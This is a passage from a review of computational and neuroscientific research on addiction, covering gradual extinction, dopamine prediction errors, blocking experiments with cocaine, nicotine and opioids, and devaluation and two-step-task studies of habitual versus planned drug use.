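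Direct tests of latent-cause models in people who use drugs are hard to find, but clinical results are broadly consistent with the theory. Cue-exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly encounter drug cues without taking the drug, has had limited long-term benefits. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal* notes that gains from such treatment may not last outside the treatment context.

Some researchers have tried to change the old memory instead of creating a new one. *The computational nature of memory modification* proposes that an animal or person updates a memory when they infer that its latent cause is active again. Reminding someone of drug use just before extinction should therefore make extinction more effective. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe a trial in which one group of smokers watched a video about smoking before each of two extinction sessions, while another group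 watched a neutral video. A month later, the first group reported smoking fewer cigarettes a day and had less carbon monoxide in their breath, though the effects on craving were modest. The method has worked better for some drugs than for others, and the trial did not measure what the smokers inferred about their situation.

### Gradual extinction

If a large prediction error leads an animal to infer a new situation, a series of small errors might instead weaken the original memory. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction with rats that had learned to fear a tone paired with a foot shock. All the rats then heard the tone 24 times. A standard group received no more shocks. A gradual group received five shocks at increasing intervals, and a reverse group received five at decreasing intervals. No group received a shock with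 the last nine tones.

A day later, the gradual group froze more than the standard group. After 30 days, however, the gradual group froze during 22% of the tone, compared with 28% in the standard group and 34% in the reverse group. The difference was larger in a second experiment, where the rats received two unexpected shocks before the test. The gradual group then froze 32% of the time, and the other groups 54% and 56%. In a 2021 corrigendum, the researchers removed one rat they had included by mistake, which did not change these conclusions.

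Kennedy and colleagues gradually reduced the strength of the shock instead of its frequency, from 0.8 milliamps in training to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and then nothing. Neither giving the same weaker shocks in a mixed order nor switching straight to the weakest shock produced the same benefit, which suggests that the benefit came from the gradual decline. Each group had only eight rats, and the benefit was not statistically significant on every test. But in combined data from 93 rats across all six experiments, gradual extinction clearly led to less spontaneous recovery (d = 0.89).

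The benefit reversed when extinction took place in a different chamber from training or began three weeks later, with gradual extinction leading to more recovery than standard extinction. Cochran and Cisler's model had predicted that neither change would matter. The results fit latent-cause theories more generally if a new place or a long delay can itself prompt an animal to infer a new situation. But they are discouraging for treatment, which often starts in an unfamiliar place and sometimes long after the person learned to use the drug.

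There is limited evidence for the effect outside studies of fear in rats. Bouton and colleagues found that gradually reducing a reward slowed relearning in animals, which suggests that the effect is not confined to fear. *The effect of gradual extinction training*, a 2024 study of fear in people, was inconclusive because participants in the gradual group still expected the unpleasant event at the end of extinction.

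For a drug, the closest equivalent would be to lower the dose in small steps while keeping the cues and surroundings the same. Latent-cause theory predicts that this would weaken the drug's original value more lastingly than stopping suddenly would. Redish's 2004 model predicts that it would not weaken the value at all, because even a small dose produces a positive prediction error. The two predictions conflict only if learning cannot cancel the drug's dopamine signal.

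## Does learning cancel the drug signal? Evidence from animals

Redish's prediction that smaller doses would not weaken a drug's value depends on the assumption that learning cannot cancel the drug's dopamine signal. Simon and Daw's account of how a planner becomes preoccupied with a drug depends on it too. Researchers have tested this assumption by checking whether rats keep learning about a drug they already predict, and by recording dopamine.

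### How a tone blocks a light

In blocking, an animal learns nothing about a new cue because another cue already predicts the reward. If a rat adds together the values of all the cues present, here a familiar tone and a new light, its error is

δ = r − [V(tone) + V(light)]

If the food is worth 1 and the tone already has a value of 1, δ is zero and the light gains no value. In a control rat that has never encountered either cue, δ starts at 1, and the tone and the light end up sharing the value.

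Extra dopamine at the moment of reward undid blocking in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment. Keiflin and Janak (2015) report in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* that the same stimulation between trials had little effect, so the timing of the dopamine mattered.

A drug that caused a similar burst with every dose should therefore prevent blocking. How clearly an experiment would show this depends on the size of D, the drug's chemical dopamine surge. The table uses Redish's equation with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Rats in the blocking group get 150 pairings of the tone with the reward, then 60 pairings of the tone and light together with the reward. Control rats get only the 60 pairings with both cues.

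| Reward | Value of the light, blocking group | Value of the light, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Drug, D = 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Drug, D = 1 | 6.00 | 6.19 |

When D is as large as the reward, blocking almost disappears. With the D of 0.025 from Redish's main simulation, the light in the blocking group ends up with a quarter of the value it has in the control group, which an experimenter could easily mistake for ordinary blocking. An experiment of this length could therefore rule out a strong non-compensable signal but not a weak one.

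### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

In 2007, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested the prediction in rats that gave themselves cocaine. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, one group first heard a tone with each dose, while the other had no cue. Both groups then got a tone and a light with each dose. In the final test, the light acted as a reward only for the rats that had started without a cue. Earlier training with the tone had therefore blocked learning about the light, as it does when the reward is food.

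Jaffe, Pham and colleagues argue in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014) that nicotine provides a better test than cocaine. Cocaine inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine strengthens their brief bursts. If those bursts carry the prediction error, nicotine is more likely to prevent blocking.

The researchers assigned 134 male rats to receive food pellets or nicotine infusions. For ten days, the rats were given a first cue (a light or a tone) 15 times a day. Half of the rats received the cue with the reward, and the others received the two separately. For four more days, a second cue also came with the reward. The researchers then gave the rats two levers, one of which turned on the second cue, and measured the share of presses on that lever. A share of 0.50 would mean that the rats had no preference for the cue.

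| Reward | Second cue, blocking group | Second cue, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Blocking was significant with food but not with nicotine, though the difference between the two rewards was not significant (p = 0.08). More importantly, the second cue had no reliable effect on behavior in either nicotine group. The control rats had learned very little about it, so there was almost no learning to block.

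Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had worked hardest for the first nicotine cue. Their share of presses fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, but the fall was not significant. In the eight comparable food rats, it fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. The researchers conclude that blocking fails in animals that respond strongly to nicotine. But a test with seven rats can easily miss a real fall, and they did not compare these rats with strong responders from the control group. The result is not good evidence that blocking fails with nicotine, but it does justify repeating the experiment with more nicotine training, as Jaffe and colleagues recommend.

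### A smaller dose than expected

In 2010, Marks and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by giving rats less cocaine than they had learned to expect. The rats then pressed the lever less, according to Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*.

Even a weak non-compensable signal would be hard to reconcile with this. Suppose a lever has a value of 1 and the reduced dose is worth 0.2. The ordinary error starts at −0.8, and at a learning rate of 0.1, ten such doses would lower the lever's value to 0.48. Under Redish's equation, δ is never less than D, so the lever's value would keep rising however small D was.

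The result counts against the maximum operator, but drugs could still add to the prediction error. In Dayan's version, which keeps D but drops the operator, the drug's value settles, and a tone already paired with the drug blocks learning about a light. A smaller dose lowers the drug's value, so gradually reducing the dose could weaken it. Dezfouli and colleagues' model predicts the same for animals with long experience of cocaine.

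Other findings count against the idea that a drug's learned value grows without limit. Lehmann and colleagues note that animals often choose a modest food reward over a drug, although this depends on the dose. They also cite work in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The rats settled at a stable pressing rate below their maximum, even though the stimulation kept releasing dopamine.

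### Dopamine at the cue and at the dose

Phillips, Stuber and colleagues (2003), in *Subsecond dopamine release promotes cocaine seeking*, saw dopamine rise twice in rats, at the cue and again at the cocaine. This is the best-known support for Redish's model. Stuber, Wightman and Carelli (2005), in *Extinction of Cocaine Self-Administration Reveals Functionally and Temporally Distinct Dopaminergic Signals*, measured dopamine every tenth of a second and found separate signals just before and just after the lever press. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests of the idea in people have given less clear results.

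A stricter test is whether the second rise depends on what the animal expects. If the rise at the dose combined an ordinary prediction error with a fixed chemical surge, it should be largest when the drug is least expected. In *Cue-induced certainty, uncertainty and errors in predicting cocaine reward*, D'Souza, Reveron and colleagues tested rats that had learned over 16 days which smells and sights went with cocaine and which with saline. Each rat then gave itself one dose of cocaine. Dopamine rose most when the cues had come equally often with cocaine and saline. It rose less when the cues predicted saline, even though cocaine was then a bigger surprise. Expectations affected the response to cocaine, but the pattern doesn't fit a simple sum of prediction error and chemical surge.

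Cocaine also seems to change error signals for other rewards. *Expectancy-Related Changes in Dopaminergic Error Signals Are Impaired by Cocaine Self-Administration* (2019), by Takahashi and colleagues, reports recordings from dopamine neurons in rats that had taken cocaine. The neurons did not show the normal drop in firing when an expected reward failed to arrive. When an unexpected reward arrived, they fired less strongly than normal and at less precise times.

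The missing dip resembles the effect of Redish's operator, which discards negative errors. But in Redish's model the fault affects only learning about the drug, whereas these rats had a lasting fault that affected other rewards and also weakened positive errors. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the neurons were receiving less accurate information about expected rewards.

While a stimulant is still in the body, its effect on learning may be closer to the operator's. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, researchers fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses to animals' choices. Cocaine and amphetamine greatly reduced learning from losses but did not affect learning from wins. An animal on these drugs would be slow to learn from any disappointment, whether or not it involved a drug.

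### Drug and sucrose cues in the same neurons

If a drug's value keeps growing, dopamine neurons should eventually respond much more to a drug cue than to a cue for an ordinary reward. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by recording how the same neurons responded to both kinds of cue. They used remifentanil, an opioid that wears off within minutes, in two experiments with 11 rats each.

In the first experiment, seven rats learned that one five-second tone came before sucrose, another came with an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third predicted nothing. Four other rats never received the drug. In 21 dopamine neurons, the average responses to the sucrose and remifentanil tones did not differ significantly, and about as many neurons responded more strongly to one as to the other. The rats went to the sucrose port much more often during the sucrose tone, which shows that they could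 tell the tones apart.

Six of the rats later worked for remifentanil and for sucrose on a schedule that required more and more presses. They kept going longer for remifentanil, so the drug was not simply a weak reward.

Neurons in the opioid-exposed rats fired faster at rest than those in the opioid-free rats and responded more to the sucrose tone, the neutral tone and the sucrose itself. Their firing still dipped normally when expected sucrose did not arrive, unlike in Takahashi's cocaine-experienced rats.

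The first experiment was limited because sucrose and remifentanil are hard to compare and some of the drug might still have been active on the next trial. In the second experiment, five rats pressed a lever and heard one of three sounds. One sound meant water at the left port, another meant the same amount of water at the right port plus remifentanil, and the third meant no reward. Six control rats received saline instead of the drug. The researchers recorded neural activity in a different chamber, where they gave no remifentanil.

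Most of the opioid-exposed rats reacted more strongly to the drug sound than to the water sound, going to the correct port sooner and more often. They also pressed the lever sooner than controls at the start of a trial, before they knew which reward was on offer. Their chance of having pressed reached 90% after about two seconds, compared with about six seconds for the controls.

The 31 neurons from the exposed rats responded slightly more to the drug sound than to the water sound. But the 38 neurons from control rats, which received saline instead of the drug, showed a similar difference, so the sounds or the ports probably caused it. The exposed rats' neurons responded more than the controls' to nearly everything: the lever, both reward sounds, the lights that confirmed a correct choice, and the water.

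A strong non-compensable signal should have produced a large difference between drug and non-drug cues. Rescaling the brain's values, which Redish proposed as a way to keep them finite, would not explain the results either, because it would shrink responses to other rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues' model also predicts smaller error signals for natural rewards after long drug use, which fits the weaker responses to unexpected reward that Takahashi reported but not the stronger ones that Lehmann reported.

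The second experiment is also a problem for the ordinary dopamine hypothesis. Most of the rats valued water with a drug more than water alone, so any theory in which dopamine signals a cue's value predicts a larger dopamine response to the drug sound.

### How much of the theory survives

Lehmann and colleagues' results may not apply to other drugs. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, a review comparing heroin with cocaine, argues that models based only on dopamine can hardly explain why rats and people value the two drugs so differently. Nicotine or cocaine cues might still produce a drug-specific dopamine response.

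Timing is another possible explanation. Sucrose changed the neurons' firing within a second, but remifentanil took about ten seconds, and its effect lasted up to two and a half minutes. Steinberg's experiment undid blocking with brief, precisely timed stimulation. The brain may not learn much about a cue that has already ended from a slow, spread-out rise. This would explain the results, but it would also mean the drug does not deliver the sharp error signal in Redish's equation.

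The recordings do not fully rule out a difference between the responses to drug and sucrose cues. In the first experiment, the researchers identified dopamine neurons partly by their firing on sucrose trials, so they would have missed any that responded only to the drug cue. They also recorded so few neurons that a modestly stronger response to the drug cue could have gone unnoticed. In the second experiment, the difference between the two confirming lights fell just short of significance in the exposed rats (p = 0.057). The researchers did not vary which sound went with which reward, and 20 of the 22 rats were male.

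Differences between individual rats also matter, but they do not support the prediction. One opioid-exposed rat, rat 8, preferred the water sound, and its neurons responded weakly, much like those of the controls. Across all the rats in the second experiment, stronger dopamine responses were associated with stronger reactions to the drug sound. Among the exposed rats alone, the correlation was weaker and not significant (p = 0.059). Strong dopamine responses may therefore contribute to drug seeking, but even the rats that reacted to the drug sound showed no clear extra neural response to it.

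Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids make dopamine neurons more excitable, which increases the response to every important cue in the place where the animal takes the drug. They call this a generalized reinforcement gain. It resembles the sensitization in Berridge and Robinson's theory, except that it is not specific to drug cues. Something else must therefore direct the extra motivation towards the drug, and they suggest that a model-based system in the orbitofrontal cortex does. They also cite a finding that patients with Parkinson's disease who developed impulse-control problems on dopamine medication released more dopamine in response to natural reward cues than patients without such problems.

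The difference between drug and non-drug cues could also arise outside the neurons that Lehmann and colleagues recorded. Local circuits can change how much dopamine a neuron releases without changing how often it fires. *Terminal Dopamine Release Kinetics in the Accumbens Core and Shell* reports that in rats with cocaine experience, a reward released too much dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens and none above baseline in its shell. In Keramati and Gutkin's hierarchy, the drug's extra value is smallest in the ventral striatum and largest in the dorsal striatum. Lehmann and colleagues recorded in the ventral tegmental area, which mainly supplies the ventral striatum, so they may have looked where the hierarchy predicts the smallest difference.

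A positive error may persist even without a drug. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* simulates an agent that represents each state by how closely it leads to the reward, assuming that it will always give in to temptation. If this representation stays fixed when the agent's behaviour changes, its values never quite match its experience, and a large positive error remains at the reward. This could apply to gambling, which Redish's drug term cannot explain. However, it makes dopamine recordings harder to interpret, because a persistent error at the dose would no longer be evidence that the drug's chemistry had caused it.

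### If dopamine reports more than reward errors

All these tests rely on the assumption that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that it also signals errors in predicting events with no value. They measured dopamine in the striatum of 14 rats while presenting four neutral cues in fixed pairs, A before B and C before D. At first, every cue triggered dopamine release. The response shrank with repetition, as expected if novelty were wearing off, but it shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict.

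In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of the cues. The dopamine response to B and D, now unpredicted, returned immediately, although these cues were no longer new. In another six rats, the response also returned when the researchers swapped the pairs, so that B followed C and D followed A. The rats had learned which cue to expect, and dopamine rose when they were wrong. The same parts of the striatum showed ordinary reward prediction errors once B began to predict food.

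If dopamine helps an animal learn which events follow which, a drug's dopamine surge could strengthen the link between a place and a particular drug without raising any stored value. A planner would then think of the drug more readily. The blocking experiments could have missed this kind of learning because they tested only whether a cue had become rewarding. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* suggests instead that drugs might give too much value to whatever cues are present while adding little to the animal's knowledge of how events are connected, because they release dopamine for much longer than a normal error signal and at less precise times.

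Costa and colleagues' final test suggests that the fault could lie in the animal's expectations. After B had come to predict food, control rats looked for food during A, which had always come before B but never with food. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, rats no longer looked for food more during A than during C, and dopamine in the nucleus accumbens no longer tracked the inferred value normally. Zong and colleagues found that cocaine disrupts how this region represents hidden states. A drug user's dopamine neurons might therefore calculate errors correctly from faulty expectations, which would fit the weak, badly timed signals in Takahashi's rats.

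## Is compulsive use habitual or planned? Evidence from devaluation and two-step tasks

Outcome devaluation can test habit theory against Hogarth's account of drug use as planned choice, because only planned responding should fall when an outcome loses value. The two-step task estimates how much a person's choices depend on planning without devaluing anything.

### Devaluation after alcohol exposure

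Researchers can devalue a food by making the animal ill or by letting it eat its fill. A related test, contingency degradation, leaves the food's value unchanged but breaks its link with the action. Food arrives whether or not the rat presses the lever, so a rat that was pressing to get food should press less.

Giannone and colleagues review the experiments on alcohol. In an early one, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for alcohol and another for food pellets. After lithium injections made the outcomes unappealing, the rats pressed less for food but kept pressing for alcohol. Corbit and colleagues found that rats became insensitive to devaluation after four weeks of working for alcohol, while rats working for sucrose were still sensitive to it after eight. But when the sucrose rats could also drink alcohol freely in their home cages, their sucrose seeking became habitual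 too. Alcohol therefore seems to promote habits in general, as amphetamine does.

Giannone and colleagues combined 10 studies, with 203 animals exposed to alcohol and 201 unexposed. Most of the animals worked for food or sugar. Devaluation or degradation reduced responding in both groups, but by about 0.6 standard deviations less in the exposed animals (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.90). The researchers found some sign of publication bias when they tested all the results together, but not when they tested each group separately.

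Giannone and colleagues conclude that alcohol shifts animals gradually towards habit instead of switching them from one system to the other. The averages fit this view, but they would look the same if some animals had become fully habitual and others had not changed.

The orbitofrontal cortex, which cocaine also disrupts, seems to be involved in the shift to habits. In one experiment, unexposed mice formed habits only when reward depended on the passage of time. Mice exposed to alcohol vapour for four weeks also formed habits when reward depended on the number of presses. They became sensitive to devaluation again when researchers activated neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex.

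Alcohol had less effect on habit formation when animals had a choice. In two studies, rats that had drunk alcohol for weeks could press two levers that delivered different foods, and they still avoided the food that had lost its value. In one study, habits appeared only after the researchers swapped the foods between the levers. The rats' continued avoidance of the devalued food fits the arbitration model of Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which behaviour stays planned when there are two actions and two outcomes. People who use drugs usually have alternatives too, so experiments with a single lever may exaggerate how habitual their behaviour is.

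### Do compulsive animals have to be habitual?

Two of the studies that Giannone and colleagues review each tested the same rats for both habit and compulsion. Smeets and colleagues gave 47 rats access to alcohol over 60 weeks and identified five with signs of addiction. These five drank more, worked harder for alcohol and were less deterred by bitter quinine. But they were no more habitual than the others in the devaluation test.

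Giuliano and colleagues found more support for habit theory. In their experiment, 17 of 26 rats sought alcohol habitually. Later, seven of the 24 rats tested for compulsion kept drinking or seeking alcohol despite quinine or foot shocks, and six of those seven had been habitual. But about two-thirds of the rats were habitual, so four or five of the seven would be expected to be habitual by chance. Ten of the 17 habitual rats never became compulsive.

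Habit may still raise the risk of compulsion, but that effect would be hard to detect with so few compulsive animals. The results count against the stronger claim that an animal must lose goal-directed control before it will accept punishment for a drug. They are also consistent with Hogarth's explanation that animals persist because they value the drug highly.

### Devaluation in people

The best-known human evidence for habit theory comes from cocaine users. Ersche and colleagues (2016), in *Carrots and sticks fail to change behavior in cocaine addiction*, tested 72 people who were dependent on cocaine and still using it, and 53 people with no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. Participants learned by trial and error which response to each animal picture earned points. The researchers then told them that some outcomes no longer earned points and asked them to respond only to pictures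 whose outcomes still did.

Cocaine users and controls responded equally often when the outcome was still valuable, but the cocaine users responded more often when it no longer was. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for performance on a similar task that did not depend on knowing the outcomes, so poorer self-control or working memory did not fully explain it.

However, the cocaine users had also learned less accurately during training, and they were worse at choosing the response that led to a valued outcome. Someone who does not know which outcome a response leads to cannot reliably withhold it when that outcome loses its value. Cocaine addiction explained about 13% of the variation in responding for worthless outcomes, but poor learning and stressful life events were stronger predictors. Ersche and colleagues therefore leave open whether the users had strong habits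 or weak goal-directed control.

In a second task, participants could avoid an electric shock to one wrist by pressing a pedal on the same side. The researchers then disconnected one wrist from the stimulator and told participants that it was safe. Even after extra training, cocaine users pressed the pedal on that side no more than controls did. But they avoided fewer real shocks, even though their skin responses showed that they had learned to expect them. Ersche and colleagues suggest that this weaker response to harm came from a lack of motivation rather than an avoidance habit.

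Results for alcohol use disorder conflict. According to Giannone and colleagues, Sjoerds and colleagues found that 31 patients knew less than 19 controls about which responses led to which outcomes. The results were the same with pictures of alcohol as with pictures of fruit. But Sjoerds and colleagues did not test whether patients would keep responding for an outcome that had lost its value. Van Timmeren and colleagues tested this in 38 patients and 22 controls. To devalue one of two snacks, they made it taste bitter and showed participants a video of the food infested with waxworms. Both groups then responded less for that snack, and the effect was unrelated to the severity of the patients' disorder.

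Researchers struggle to produce habits in people at all. Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training made people's responses habitual, as it does in rats, but de Wit and colleagues failed to reproduce this in a large study with several devaluation procedures. If practice on a task does not make healthy people more habitual, the task may be unable to detect a stronger tendency to form habits in patients. When patients perform worse on such a task, the reason may be poor learning or attention.

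Contingency degradation may be a more sensitive test. In *Goal-directed and habitual control in human substance use*, Doñamayor, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) describe the human evidence as mixed but note more habitual responding in severely affected groups, both in some devaluation tasks and with contingency degradation. One such study found this pattern in people with cocaine use disorder. Giannone and colleagues found no comparable studies of alcohol use disorder.

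### How the two-step task works

In a common version of the two-step task, the participant first chooses between two spaceships. The blue ship flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the purple planet on the other 30%. The green ship's chances are reversed. On each planet, the participant chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving a reward changes slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

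The rare trips are the most informative. Suppose the blue ship makes a rare trip to the purple planet and an alien there gives a reward. A model-free learner credits the blue ship with the reward and tends to choose it again. A planner uses the fact that the green ship goes there more often, and tends to switch to it.

| Previous trip | Result | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (70%) | Reward | Repeats the ship | Repeats the ship |
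| Rare (30%) | Reward | Repeats the ship | Switches |
| Common (70%) | No reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare (30%) | No reward | Switches | Repeats the ship |

Most people's choices fall between these two patterns, so researchers fit the same weighted average of planned and stored values as in the arbitration models. The planner's weight, written w in those models and ω here, runs from 0 (stored values only) to 1 (planning only).

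Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the reward raises the value of the purple alien to 0.75. If the model-free system gives the blue ship full credit, its stored value also rises to 0.75, while the green ship's stays at 0.5. The planner calculates each ship's value from how often it goes to each destination. The blue ship is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and the green ship 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. Under the softmax rule with β = 4.8, a typical fitted value, a pure model-free learner would choose the blue ship again 77% of the time and a pure planner 38% of the time.

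### Results in people who use drugs

Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, gave the task to several groups of patients and compared each group with three times as many healthy volunteers. In 22 people who had stopped using methamphetamine, ω averaged 0.22, against 0.35 in their controls (p = 0.029), a difference of about half a standard deviation. In the spaceship example, this difference would raise the chance of choosing the blue ship again from 65% to 70%.

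The 30 people with alcohol dependence did not differ from their controls (average ω of 0.32 vs. 0.33). Those who had been abstinent longer had a higher ω. Planning may recover during abstinence, or people who plan more may find it easier to stay abstinent. People with binge eating disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder also had a low ω, so drug exposure cannot be the only cause of low ω.

Two studies by Sebold and colleagues, both described by Giannone and colleagues, reached different results for alcohol. In the first, 26 patients planned less than 26 controls, especially after unrewarded trials, but slower thinking in the patients could explain the difference. The second, with 90 patients and 96 controls, found no overall difference. *Addiction as Learned Behavior Patterns* describes this as a failure to replicate the first result, and adds that patients who did badly after treatment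 did not plan less overall than those who did well. However, ω did help predict relapse when combined with what patients expected alcohol to do for them, and those who relapsed also had weaker brain signals related to planning.

Gillan and colleagues tested 1,413 people online and found that those with more severe alcohol problems planned slightly less. Reduced planning correlated more specifically with a broader trait of compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts, which fits Voon's results across disorders. Another online study of 839 people found no association between planning and alcohol use.

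Studies of drinkers without a diagnosis are also mixed. *The involuntary nature of binge drinking* reports lower ω in severe binge drinkers, who had been drunk at least once a week for six months. Among 188 young male social drinkers, planning was unrelated to current drinking. But when researchers followed up 146 of them three years later, those who had planned less were more likely to have developed binge drinking. Low planning may therefore come before heavy drinking in some people. It does not seem to explain why alcohol problems run in families, since *Risk Factors for Addiction and Their Association with Model-Based Behavioral Control* reports no difference in planning in healthy adults whose fathers were dependent on alcohol.

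A later study of methamphetamine users did not reproduce Voon's result. *Model-based and model-free mechanisms in methamphetamine use disorder* (Robinson, Mahlberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 users in treatment with 31 controls of similar age, education, verbal IQ and socioeconomic status. Robinson and colleagues point out that Voon's controls had higher intelligence than the users and that many came from a different country, both of which could affect planning.

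Robinson and colleagues also replaced ω with separate strengths for planning and for stored values, because ω measures only the balance between them. If planning has a strength of 1 and stored values a strength of 2, ω is 1/3. Halving the strength of planning lowers ω to 0.2, but so does doubling the strength of stored values. A low ω could therefore reflect either weak planning or strong model-free learning.

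When planning and reliance on stored values were measured separately, the methamphetamine users relied less on stored values than the controls did, the opposite of what habit theory suggests. They were less likely to repeat a choice that had just brought a reward, though this improved over the next six weeks. The evidence that they planned as much as the controls was weak, since the data were only about 1.8 times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed. The controls themselves showed little sign of planning, so the users had little room to do worse.

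Robinson and colleagues describe a rat experiment in which methamphetamine impaired both model-based and model-free learning. Rats with weaker model-free learning before any access to the drug later took more of it. Together with the human results, this suggests that methamphetamine users may have general difficulty learning from outcomes rather than an unusually strong habit system.

Drug use might also affect how people adjust their planning to circumstances. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (Ramakrishnan, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 people who drank at least several times a month with 34 who drank less than once a month or not at all. In this version of the two-step task, each ship always flew to the same planet, and planning reliably earned more. The experimenters multiplied the reward by five on half the trials.

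Overall, the two groups planned about equally. When the stakes rose, the non-drinkers planned more (p = 0.016) but the drinkers did not (p = 0.61), and the groups' responses differed significantly (p = 0.013). This difference could reflect a fault in arbitration, or the drinkers may have found the extra effort less worthwhile. But the groups did not differ significantly in planning at either level of stakes, and most of the drinkers did not have a diagnosed disorder. The drinkers were also older, and other studies have found that this kind of adjustment declines with age, although age was not significantly related to ω in this study.

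### Planning and the intention to drink less

If ω measures something that matters in addiction, it should help predict what people do outside the laboratory. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, tested 67 people with alcohol use disorder, none of whom was trying to stop drinking completely. Participants did the two-step task once, then used smartphones for up to a year to report what they had drunk each day and, every eight days, whether they planned to drink less than usual.

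People with more severe alcohol use disorder did not have a lower ω. People with a high ω did not drink less in general or plan to cut down more often, but they were more successful when they did plan to cut down. On days when people planned to cut down, typical consumption in the fitted model was 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest ω and 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest. (A small glass of wine contains about 12 grams.) The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 14.4 grams.

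The association remained after the researchers adjusted for reasoning, working memory and thinking speed. It came mainly from people not drinking at all on some days, rather than drinking less on the days they drank. The researchers measured ω before the drinking they recorded, so that drinking could not have caused the differences in ω. An unmeasured trait, such as conscientiousness, could still have affected both. The study had no control group, so the association may not be specific to addiction.

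The result suggests that planning serves whatever goal a person has at the time, so good planners are better at cutting down on drinking when they intend to, but no less likely than others to drink when they want to. This fits Hogarth's view that people with addictions can act on their goals. But it also supports a more limited version of habit theory, in which weak planning makes people less able to carry out an intention to cut down.

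### What the two-step task measures

Model-free learning in the two-step task is not the same as habit, because a model-free learner changes its choices within a few trials when the rewards change. Heinz and colleagues add that both strategies earn rewards in the task, so people may choose the model-free one deliberately. Robinson and colleagues note that planning does not necessarily earn more in the version addiction researchers use most often. A low ω may therefore show that someone is sensibly saving effort when planning brings no benefit.

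The instructions also matter. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite evidence that people who misunderstand the task can look model-free, and simulations in which purely model-free agents look like planners. They gave participants a detailed story about space travel to make the task easier to understand. Their participants' average ω was 0.63, nearly twice that of the healthy volunteers in Voon's study, although most had an alcohol use disorder. The two studies used different rewards and slightly different models, so their values are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that task design can affect ω far more than a diagnosis does.

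Estimates of ω for individuals are also imprecise. Ebrahimi and colleagues simulated participants with a known ω and then estimated it from their choices. The estimated and true values correlated at 0.82, so about a third of the variation in the estimates was noise, even though the simulated participants behaved exactly as the model assumed. Real people may use other strategies, and their ω may change with time or circumstances. Robinson's study gave slight evidence that both users and controls planned more at the second session, and Voon and colleagues note that stress or a demanding second task can shift healthy people towards model-free choices. Such noise makes real group differences harder to find and could explain some of the null results.

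Finally, the rewards in these tasks are usually money or points, and participants learn the task in an hour or two. Habit theory is mainly about drug-related responses repeated over years. Someone might smoke out of habit but still plan well in a new task, so normal performance does not rule out a drug habit. For the same reason, a low ω is not evidence that drug use itself is habitual.

### How much of each theory survives

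The evidence from animals supports habit theory's claim that drug exposure can weaken goal-directed control, even over food, but not the claim that compulsive use must be habitual. Ersche's study is consistent with stronger habits in cocaine users, but its results could also reflect poor knowledge of what their actions lead to. There is little support for a general loss of planning in alcohol use disorder. Heinz and colleagues accept this, but argue that some drug use may be habitual even if a person's general ability to plan is normal.

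Hogarth's claim that people can be addicted and still act on their goals also remains defensible. The stronger claim that drugs leave planning intact is harder to defend, at least for cocaine. In *The selective D3 Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight*, Panayi, Shetty and colleagues (2024) let rats take either cocaine or sucrose for two weeks, then waited four weeks before testing them. The rats first heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, without any reward. They then received sugar pellets with B but nothing with D. Finally, the researchers played A and C on their own.

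Neither A nor C had ever come with food, so a rat could expect pellets after A only by combining what it had learned about A leading to B with what it had learned about B bringing pellets. Rats with a history of sucrose searched for food more during A than during C. Rats with a history of cocaine did not, although they had learned about B just as well. Cocaine had therefore damaged the ability to connect events, which planning requires. The damage was not permanent, since cocaine-experienced rats performed like the sucrose rats when they received a compound that blocks dopamine D3 receptors before each session.

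The strongest human evidence for planned drug use comes from experiments that devalue the drug itself, such as Hogarth's study of people who had just smoked. But the smokers chose between two keys that earned different rewards, and rats that had drunk alcohol for weeks also remained goal-directed when given such a choice. The same smokers might still light a cigarette out of habit when a packet is open in front of them and no other reward is available.

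## What model parameters fitted to patients show

Researchers cannot observe the planning weight ω directly, so they estimate it by fitting a model to a person's choices. They use the same method with simpler tasks to estimate how quickly people with addictions learn, how consistently they choose and how they respond to risk.

### From choices to parameters

In many of these tasks, people choose repeatedly between options and learn by trial and error which one pays out more often. A model, such as a simple learner with the softmax rule, assigns a probability to each choice. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole run of choices under particular parameter values. A computer searches for the values that fit the choices best.

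Suppose someone chooses six times between machines A and B. Both machines start with a value of 0.5. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The table shows the probability of each choice for three learners. The slow learner and the noisy learner each differ from the first in only one parameter.

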